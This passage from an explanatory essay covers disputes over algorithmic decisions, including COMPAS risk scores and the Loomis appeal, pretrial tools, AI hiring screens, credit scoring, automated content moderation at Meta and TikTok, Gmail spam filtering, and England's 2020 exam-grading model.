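Broward County's figures fit the formula. If Black defendants had had the white base rate of 39 per cent, with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as before, their false positive rate would have been about 27 per cent instead of 45. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates. Some critics of ProPublica had preferred a much higher cut-off for "high risk", but Chouldechova found that the error rates stayed unequal even then.

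### From accuracy to values

A more accurate score would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the remaining mistakes. A judge and a defendant can care about different measures without either making a statistical error. A judge looking at a score of 8 wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate.

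A county could equalise false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. This would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which American courts would probably not allow. It would also release more people who commit further crimes, and many of their victims might be Black. As with card fraud, the right cut-off also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone who does not.

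The base rates are also disputable, because ProPublica and Northpointe could count arrests but not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and some of the score's correct predictions only predict what the police will do. Even a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups can then bring this difference in policing into a judge's decision.

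ProPublica's claim that the software was biased sounded purely factual, and Northpointe answered it with its own statistics. Chouldechova's result meant that more data could not settle their dispute, because fairness, as she writes, is a social and ethical concept. The formula cannot determine which group should bear more of the mistakes.

### Eric Loomis's appeal

In early 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that showed high risk on all three bars, along with a warning that risk scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

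The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, also citing the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

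The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica's story. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same chart as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers printed in the report, which included his 12 previous arrests. The court said he could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. It accepted the use of sex because it made predictions more accurate. Scores that ignore sex can overstate women's risk compared with men's, as the "high" label did in Broward County.

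The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that no study had tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that research suggests it might rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

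Checking the answers used to calculate a risk score gives people only a limited way to contest it. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after a parole board denied him parole in 2016, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the company kept the weights secret. *The Age of Secrecy* suggests that such errors may be common.

The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, but any judge can say it, and a defendant has almost no way to prove otherwise.

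A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the written warnings would do little. The warnings call for scepticism without specifying how much, and a number can influence people's decisions even when they know it is unreliable. One of the court's justices complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS and that it had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief explaining the tool.

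The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS on people entering its custody, and the results influence which programmes they join and how closely officers supervise them.

### The reformers who changed their minds

Many of the people who introduced scores into bail hearings wanted to keep fewer people in jail. Under cash bail, defendants who can't pay stay locked up. Reformers hoped that judges who saw a low score would release more people without asking for money.

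The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the best-known tool of this kind. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The PSA uses nine facts, such as age, pending charges and missed court dates, and requires no interview. The points for each are public, so a defence lawyer can calculate a client's score by hand.

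The PSA, which was not secret, also drew criticism, which suggests that secrecy was not the main objection to COMPAS. More than 100 civil rights organisations signed a statement against pretrial risk scores in 2018. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, by Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, introduced a later statement by 27 researchers. They objected that the tools do not accurately measure the risks that the law tells judges to consider, partly because many define flight and danger too broadly. Such definitions can treat someone who misses a court date because of a late bus as having fled.

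The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit group in Baltimore, reversed its position on risk scores. It had campaigned for them as a replacement for cash bail and helped them spread to most states, according to *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020). New Jersey adopted them in 2014, partly at the group's urging.

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for pretrial risk assessment tools. "We were wrong," it wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. It said that more people had gone free before trial in some places but not in many others, and that racial disparities had persisted in both. It also said that it had not listened properly to civil rights groups or to people who had been through the system. It now opposed the tools "regardless of their science, brand, or age" because all of them relied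 on data that reflected structural racism, an objection that greater accuracy could not answer.

Both supporters and critics of risk scores could cite New Jersey's results. The state's courts reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Black people still made up about 54 per cent of the jail population, the same share as in 2012. The state almost entirely stopped using cash bail when it introduced the score, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the score.

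In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Bail companies, which stood to lose their business, paid for much of the campaign against it. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they distrusted the scores.

Other scholars thought the institute had given up too easily. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* reviews the evidence on accuracy, racial bias and detention, and concludes that scores can reduce detention for people of all races when judges use them. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that Kentucky's judges released somewhat more people after a 2011 law required them to consider scores, but that most of the effect faded as they returned to their old habits. Without a score, judges usually rely on their own estimates of risk, and research has generally found formulas to be at least as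 accurate.

A judge's private estimate is much harder to criticise than a recorded score. ProPublica could compare thousands of COMPAS scores with what happened later because the county had recorded the scores. A judge who feels that a defendant looks dangerous may be no less biased, but leaves no number to audit.

Courts still use risk scores despite the arguments about them. *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026), a presentation to Hawaii's legislators, counts 23 other states that use pretrial risk assessment. California requires courts to test their tools at least every three years, and the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* publishes the results for four tools. In Oregon, JSP's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (2026) tested the PSA on local cases to help the county decide what to do next. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical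 Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (October 2026) urges states to make courts use a validated score at the earliest bail decision, but never as the only reason to detain someone. R Street favours free markets and limited government, so support for the tools no longer comes mainly from the reformers who first promoted them.

### Job applicants and Workday

Loomis at least knew that a score existed, but someone who applies for a job online may be rejected without learning whether a person or a program read the application.

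Derek Mobley says that Workday's software, which many large employers use to handle applications, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had looked at his application. He sued in 2023. The lawsuit now alleges discrimination against Black applicants, women, disabled people and those over 40, and in 2025 the judge allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim.

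On 22 June 2026 the judge let most of the latest claims against Workday go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state. The judge disagreed, because the company allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure.

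Workday says that the claims are false, that its software considers only qualifications, and that it does not make hiring decisions. That last point shows why blame is difficult to assign in hiring, since the employer and the software company can each blame the other. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

More than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys that Claims Journal cites, yet there have been few lawsuits over them. Experts quoted in Claims Journal suggest that many applicants do not know about the software and that such cases are complicated to bring. Applicants also cannot see who else applied. A single rejection has many possible innocent explanations, and a pattern of discrimination shows up only when someone compares thousands of rejections.

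Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software for racial and sex bias. Researchers from Cornell University and other organisations checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their software was covered, so a missing audit did not prove a violation.

In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, a company that rates candidates, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If a court agrees that the ratings count as consumer reports, applicants would gain the right to see them and correct mistakes, as borrowers have been able to do with their credit reports for more than half a century.

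### How credit scores became routine

In the 1960s American credit bureaus kept files on millions of people who generally could not see them. A file might include newspaper clippings about an arrest or a divorce. Investigators who wrote reports for insurers and employers asked neighbours about a person's drinking and love life. Bureaus often forbade lenders to show applicants their reports. At congressional hearings, witnesses described the harm false reports had done.

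The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to learn what was in their credit files and to dispute errors. A lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to say which bureau had supplied it. Women's groups then campaigned against lenders that ignored a wife's income or demanded a husband's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants the right to know the specific reasons.

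Credit scores benefited from these laws. The rules under the 1974 law allowed statistically sound scoring, and a lender accused of discrimination could defend a formula more easily than a loan officer's impression. Scoring still had critics, and in 1979 senators held hearings on whether card issuers should be able to mark applicants down for their ZIP code. Fair, Isaac and Company had sold scoring systems to lenders since the late 1950s, but it did not introduce its general-purpose FICO score until 1989.

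FICO scores, like COMPAS scores, come from an unpublished formula and differ by race. They run from 300 to 850, and the company publishes the approximate weight of each type of information, such as 35 per cent for payment history. The Federal Reserve told Congress in 2007 that average credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were about 54 for white people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for Black people. It also found that Black borrowers fell behind on payments somewhat more often than their scores predicted, so the scores did not understate their ability to repay on average. Chouldechova's formula still implies that if lenders refuse everyone below a certain score, Black applicants who would have repaid are likely to be refused more often than white applicants who would have repaid.

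People seem to have accepted credit scores for some reason other than a liking for formulas. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed volunteers predictions about whether loan applicants would repay. They told some volunteers that a statistical model had made the predictions and others that a human analyst had. The predictions were identical, but people judged the model's to be less fair. The gap tended to widen when the predictions were biased against women.

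Applicants' right to know why they were refused probably helped credit scoring avoid accountability disputes. A refused applicant might learn that their card balances were too high for their credit limits, which tells them what to change, whereas Loomis could do nothing about his 12 arrests. Borrowers can also try another lender, and lenders lose money when they turn away good customers. For many people, a formula was also better than a loan officer who distrusted Black applicants or single women.

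### Millions of individual complaints

The laws do not seem to have satisfied people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer regulator, received more than three million complaints in 2024, up from about 350,000 in 2019. More than four fifths of the 2024 complaints were about credit or consumer reporting. Part of the growth comes from companies that charge people to "repair" their credit and submit complaints in bulk, so errors have not necessarily become ten times as common.

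Better evidence on errors comes from a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found a mistake that might affect their score. After they complained, bureaus changed the reports of about a fifth of all participants, and about 5 per cent moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans. If the same were true of 200 million Americans, 10 million would be paying too much or risking refusal because of someone else's mistake. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports and the campaign group WorkMoney, 44 per cent of volunteers found an error and 27 per cent found a serious one. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, so those shares are probably too high for the whole population.

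Correcting an error can also be difficult. A credit bureau typically converts a complaint into a short code, sends it to the lender that supplied the information, and accepts the lender's answer. In January 2025 the consumer regulator fined Equifax, one of the three main bureaus, $15 million for failings that included ignoring documents people had sent and letting deleted errors reappear. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month.

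Disputes over credit reports rarely become public because each concerns one person's file. The bureau can correct the file, or refuse to, without anyone asking whether the scoring system is fair. Individual appeals against Robodebt also dealt with only one person's case at a time. Unlike Robodebt, however, a credit bureau's formula is lawful, so a class action cannot easily overturn it.

The laws settled part of the original dispute. Lenders no longer rely on neighbours' gossip, and they cannot openly refuse a woman because she is married. But the rights to access and correction help only people whose files are wrong. People with accurate files have to argue about what information should count, and they need a regulator or a legislature to change that.

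Medical debt is a recent example. In January 2025 the consumer regulator banned it from the credit reports that lenders use, arguing that an unpaid medical bill is a poor predictor of whether someone will repay a loan. It expected the rule to remove about $49 billion of debt from the records of 15 million people. Industry groups sued, the regulator's new leadership took their side, and a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in July. Patients who really owe the money can't dispute the debt as an error.

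## Content moderation and spam filtering

Many arguments about social media, like the one over medical debt, concern the rule itself rather than a mistake in applying it. A user may agree that a post broke Facebook's rule on hate speech and still think the rule is wrong. Software now does most content moderation, the enforcement of such rules. E-mail spam filters also classify and hide enormous numbers of messages, yet for years hardly anyone outside the industry argued about them.

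### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a picture, the platform first compares it with material it has already banned, such as known images of child sexual abuse. To do this, software reduces the picture to a short string of bits called a hash. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel produces a completely different string, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Meta has one that is 256 bits long. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of those bits, and a platform might treat a difference of up to about 30 as a match.

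Matching works well when an image is unacceptable in any context. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and more than 2 million of them were about shared photos and videos, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Few people want Meta to stop reporting this material. But a news report that shows part of a terrorist video may match the same database entry as the original.

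New material has no match, so a classifier, a model trained on posts that people have labelled, estimates how likely each post is to break each rule. The platform then sets thresholds for acting on these scores. For hate speech, it might delete posts that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.6, and send the rest to human reviewers, showing those posts to fewer users until they are reviewed. If a million posts a day fall between the two thresholds and a reviewer can judge 400 a day, the platform needs 2,500 reviewers on duty every day for that one rule. It can shorten the queue by raising the lower threshold, which leaves more hate speech up, or by lowering the upper one, which deletes more innocent posts without human review.

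When a platform removes a post, the user may get a notice and a chance to appeal. European Union law requires platforms to give a reason and disclose whether software made the decision, both when they remove a post and when they reduce its reach. Elsewhere, users may never find out that a platform has reduced their posts' reach.

Meta is now handing much of the reviewers' work to large language models. The models handled about half of review requests by June 2026, and the company wanted to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, 2026). Meta says the models make 13 per cent fewer errors than people. Some of its employees told the *Guardian* that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that the models handle nuance poorly, especially outside English (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Employees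 Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns*, 2026). One of them pointed out that automated mistakes can happen on a larger scale. This had already happened in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly removed.

### What a 1 per cent error rate means

TikTok removed about 189 million videos between April and June 2025, roughly 0.7 per cent of those uploaded. Software made 87 per cent of these removals. TikTok later restored about 7.5 million of the removed videos, or 4 per cent. The true error rate was probably higher, because many people never appeal and a second reviewer can repeat the first one's mistake.

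Meta estimates its errors directly by calculating "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Social Media Today quotes its figures for July to September 2025 as more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta counted about 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. These numbers imply at least 490 million removals in three months.

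At this scale, a 1 per cent error rate could mean very different things. Meta said people posted "hundreds of billions" of items in the quarter, so the table uses an assumed total of 200 billion.

| Error rate | Wrong removals in the quarter | Wrong removals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all posts | 2 billion | 22 million |
| 1% of removals | 4.9 million | 53,000 |
| Meta's own count, about 11% of removals | 52.7 million | 573,000 |

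Meta could truthfully say that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of posts, while a critic could use the same data to say that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows a slight improvement, with precision (the share of removals that were correct) at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

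Precision does not account for the harmful posts that Meta misses. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up about 0.2 per cent of what people viewed in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 0.15 per cent at the end of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to world events. Precision also measures removals only against Meta's own rules, so a removal counts as correct even if half of users reject the rule behind it.

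### Meta's change of policy in 2025

Meta rewrote some of those rules on 7 January 2025. It ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections to each other's posts. Software would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, but for lesser ones Meta would mostly wait for a user to report the post. Meta would also require a higher level of confidence before the software removed anything.

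The company also loosened its hate speech rules, allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Ortutay (2025) reports in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited "recent elections" as a catalyst. He admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but said it would take down fewer innocent people's posts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, accused Meta of neglect. Its report *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97 per cent of key areas, including bullying and incitement to violence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, some of which had reportedly hidden LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). After reading the new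 hate speech rules, it condemned Meta for loosening them selectively, in a way that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

Both supporters and critics of Meta's policy changes could find evidence in the results. Meta said its moderation mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half within one quarter, though it did not explain how it calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The same article reports that violent content and harassment on Facebook rose.

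People would disagree about whether a post calling gay people mentally ill should stay up even if the moderation software made no mistakes. The people the post insults can complain of neglect if Meta leaves it up, and its author can complain of censorship if Meta removes it. Risk scores raised a similar problem, but that dispute was over how to divide mistakes between groups.

Meta has not gone back to its old policy. It has asked its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, for advice on extending Community Notes to other countries.

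### American inquiries into censorship

Republicans had complained for years that platforms censored conservatives. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the plaintiffs' request for an injunction in 2024 because they had not shown a clear enough link between the officials' pressure and the removal of their own posts. A related lawsuit against researchers who study disinformation ended in dismissal in July 2026, as Masnick recounts on the technology blog Techdirt.

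Under President Trump, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in February 2025 into what it called tech censorship. It has also investigated whether YouTube deceived users by suspending accounts or demoting videos that its terms seemed to allow. By the end of August 2026, the FTC was in the last stage of preparing a lawsuit, though the investigation could still end without one, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026).

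Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has argued that a platform may choose its rules but must then follow them. Under this approach, the agency doesn't have to decide which videos YouTube should allow. Violations might be hard to prove in court, though, because platforms word their rules on topics such as misinformation loosely enough to permit many different decisions.

The same administration has pressed platforms to remove groups and apps. Masnick, Bode and colleagues describe how Pam Bondi, then attorney general, got Meta and Apple to comply. A court found in 2026 that such demands violated the right to free speech. In June, Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill against such government pressure. Masnick and Gellis cautiously praise the bill.

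### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024. It requires them to let people report illegal content, to explain their decisions and to hear complaints, but leaves them to decide which lawful opinions to remove. The largest platforms must also assess and try to reduce the risks their services create.

The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for blue check marks that could mislead users about who was behind an account. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still fighting the fine in court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend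 its stand against X*, 2026).

The shopping platform Temu received a €200 million fine because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping rather than an examination of Temu's own service. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) also describes preliminary findings about infinite scrolling and other potentially addictive features. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

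None of these cases depended on whether a platform should have removed a particular opinion, but American officials have still called the Act censorship.

The European Commission has pressed Meta to make illegal content easier to report and removals easier to appeal. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of Meta's promises legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). People who appeal a removal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. Until now, someone locked out of a Facebook page could not attach a document to prove they owned it. Meta has four months to make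 the changes.

Three days later the Commission provisionally found that Meta was removing too little. Millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Fewer scams and fairer appeals are compatible goals, though stricter screening would probably bring more appeals from honest advertisers.

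### Do appeals calm disputes?

A user in the European Union can first complain to the platform, free of charge. By the Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million decisions through such complaints in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

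Meta users anywhere can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020 and whose rulings on individual posts are binding. In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or about one for every 8,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in about nine out of ten cases, but it picks difficult and important cases, so that figure is weak evidence of Meta's ordinary error rate.

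An appeal probably ends the matter for most people who get their post back. But these reversals also show everyone else how often platforms are wrong, and critics can cite them. People who lose their appeals may be angrier than before. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented more than 700 complaints across Europe in 2026, and that its founder said account holders had mostly failed to get redress under the Act. These complainants are probably not typical, since people whose appeals succeed have little reason to contact such a group.

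Some of this anger comes from doubt about whether a person ever reads the appeal. Meta said in 2026 that people would keep overseeing high-risk decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta apparently also automates some of its complaint handling.

Most appeals are only about whether Meta applied its rule correctly. The Oversight Board can also recommend a different rule. Meta says it has agreed to carry out, or to consider the feasibility of, 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. As a result of one recommendation, users can have a strike, a mark against their account, removed after a short lesson on the rules. More than 7.1 million Facebook users qualified in one three-month period, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight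 Board*. This helps far more people than 50 rulings on single posts could, but a new rule can also cause new disputes.

### Two hours for a candidate

In October 2026 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign complained to the country's electoral court that Meta had restricted his posts and that automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day.

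Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Meta listed 17 measures for the court, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Prosecutors replied that the errors differed between the candidates, which a purely technical fault would not easily explain. Lula won the election, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

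In the United States that month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high activity on the account. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The changed explanation made it harder for organisers to believe the suspension was an accident, though it may have been.

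### How a spam filter decides

Spam filters work in much the same way as content moderation. They check a message against lists of known bad senders, calculate a score and apply a threshold. Many early filters scored messages by their words. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If "refund" appears in 5 per cent of spam and 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail, finding it multiplies the odds by 50. If "Tuesday" appears in 1 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail, finding it divides the odds by 10. A message with both words has odds of 5 to 1, or an 83 per cent chance of being spam, so a filter with a threshold of 95 per cent would deliver it.

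Modern filters also check whether the sender can prove its identity and how often recipients have clicked "report spam". Google says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If 0.1 per cent of those were legitimate, the filter would wrongly block 15 million messages a day, about 26 times the number of posts Meta wrongly removed by its own count.

Few recipients complain about spam filters, partly because they largely agree on what spam is. When they disagree, one person can mark a shop's newsletter as spam and a neighbour can keep receiving it, whereas Facebook has to decide whether a post stays up for everyone. Recipients can also move a message from the spam folder back to the inbox themselves. This remedy is limited because many people rarely check the folder and the filter rejects some mail before it gets there.

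Senders are worse off than recipients because they usually can't see which folder their message went to and can't move it. A sender who wants to complain needs some way to compare how its mail is filtered with how other senders' mail is filtered.

### Republicans and Gmail

In 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University published a comparison of how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo filtered campaign e-mails during the 2020 election. They had opened accounts with each service, signed up to candidates' mailing lists, and recorded where the messages went. Gmail marked about 68 per cent of Republican campaign e-mails as spam and 8 per cent of Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*.

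Outlook and Yahoo had smaller gaps in the opposite direction. The Gmail gap also came from accounts whose owners had not yet trained the filter, and it shrank sharply once the researchers began moving messages out of the spam folder. Goldman (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that the researchers did not find that Google had intended any bias, and that they objected to how Republicans presented their work. The gap could have come from how the parties' campaigns sent their mail or how other recipients had reacted to it.

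The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections (Colvin and Liedtke 2022, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*). The RNC alleged that Gmail had diverted its messages to spam for a few days each month, and Google denied any discrimination. Reid, in *The Conservative Bias Panic Comes for Gmail’s Spam Detection*, saw the suit as extending older complaints about social media to an unexpected target. The Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate complaint in early 2023, and a federal judge in California dismissed the lawsuit in 2024.

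The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The judges noted that the RNC was not a Gmail user and that filtering is a service Google provides to its users. They added that making Google answer to senders could discourage useful filtering. TechFreedom, a think tank, had warned the court that every filtering decision could otherwise lead to a federal lawsuit. The court did not decide whether the filter had been biased, so the ruling gave Republicans no reason to change their minds about that.

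By then they had found another place to pursue their complaints. In August 2025 Ferguson wrote to the head of Google's parent company, warning that Gmail might be breaking consumer protection law if it treated the parties' mail differently. This dispute concerned messages linking to WinRed, the main Republican donation platform. Less than three weeks later, Google stopped using an outside blacklist that had been wrongly flagging those messages.

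*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports on a study, published in July 2026, which estimated that spam filtering during two periods of 2025 cost Republicans $117 million. The study estimated that 142,126 first-time donations were lost, or about $820 each. That seems high for a first gift in response to an e-mail, so the total may depend heavily on assumptions about how much each donor would have given. First-time donations fell on Outlook and Yahoo as well as Gmail, which makes a partisan plot at Google a less likely explanation.

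In September 2026 Google gave political senders of both parties a way around Gmail's usual spam filter. Even on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) reported the news under the headline "Oh, Good". Horne (2026) explains in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* that campaigns must verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent. If that rate means complaints per message delivered, a campaign that sends one email to a million Gmail users can still qualify when almost 3,000 of them report it as spam.

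## Which task features separate the quiet systems from the disputed ones

Spam filters and content moderation use similar methods, but only moderation is a constant political issue, so the method does not explain which systems people dispute. Two other cases are hard to explain by more obvious features: whether people can see a decision, whether they can appeal it, and how much they stand to lose. England's exam regulator published the formula behind its 2020 grades, but public anger forced it to abandon the grades within days. The software that ranks Americans for donated kidneys can determine who lives, yet people accepted it for decades.

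### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams because of Covid-19. Pupils still needed grades, especially those taking A levels, the exams English universities use to select students. Ofqual, the regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have got and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent to 13.9 per cent in one year, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools graded more generously than others. Ofqual therefore relied mainly on teachers' rankings of pupils and used a statistical model to decide how many pupils in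 each school would get each grade.

The model started from the school's recent results in the subject. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors:

P = c + r(q − p)

P is the predicted share of pupils who reach a given grade or better, and c is the share who reached it in previous years. The model used national data to estimate q, the share of this year's pupils who would normally reach that grade given their earlier exam results, and p, the same share for previous pupils. The weight r is lower when many pupils' earlier results are missing.

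In an example from Ofqual, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils got a B or better. For this year's class of 35, q was 43.7 per cent, p was 38.3 per cent and r was 0.89. The prediction was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 per cent, or about 17 pupils, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got at least a B. The same method gave three pupils an A* and left the pupil in 35th place without a pass, whatever grades the teachers had suggested. A last step moved some pupils near a grade boundary up or down to bring national results into line with a national prediction.

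Ofqual let very small classes keep their teachers' grades because past results are a poor guide to a class of four. For classes of roughly 5 to 15, it blended the teachers' grades with the model's, and for larger classes it used the model alone. Small classes are more common in private schools, so the exception tended to protect pupils who were already better off.

Trendall (2021), in *Was 2020 a watershed for public sector use of algorithms?*, reports that about two in five grades were lower than the teachers had suggested. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. The other 3.6 per cent differed by two or more grades. Ofqual counted about 733,000 A-level entries in 2019, so a similar number in 2020 would mean about 26,000 grades with a difference that large.

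The model may have been nearly as accurate as ordinary exams. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, it came within one grade of the true result for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this comparable to the consistency of normal marking. But the test left out small groups and assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly.

### Publication did not save the grades

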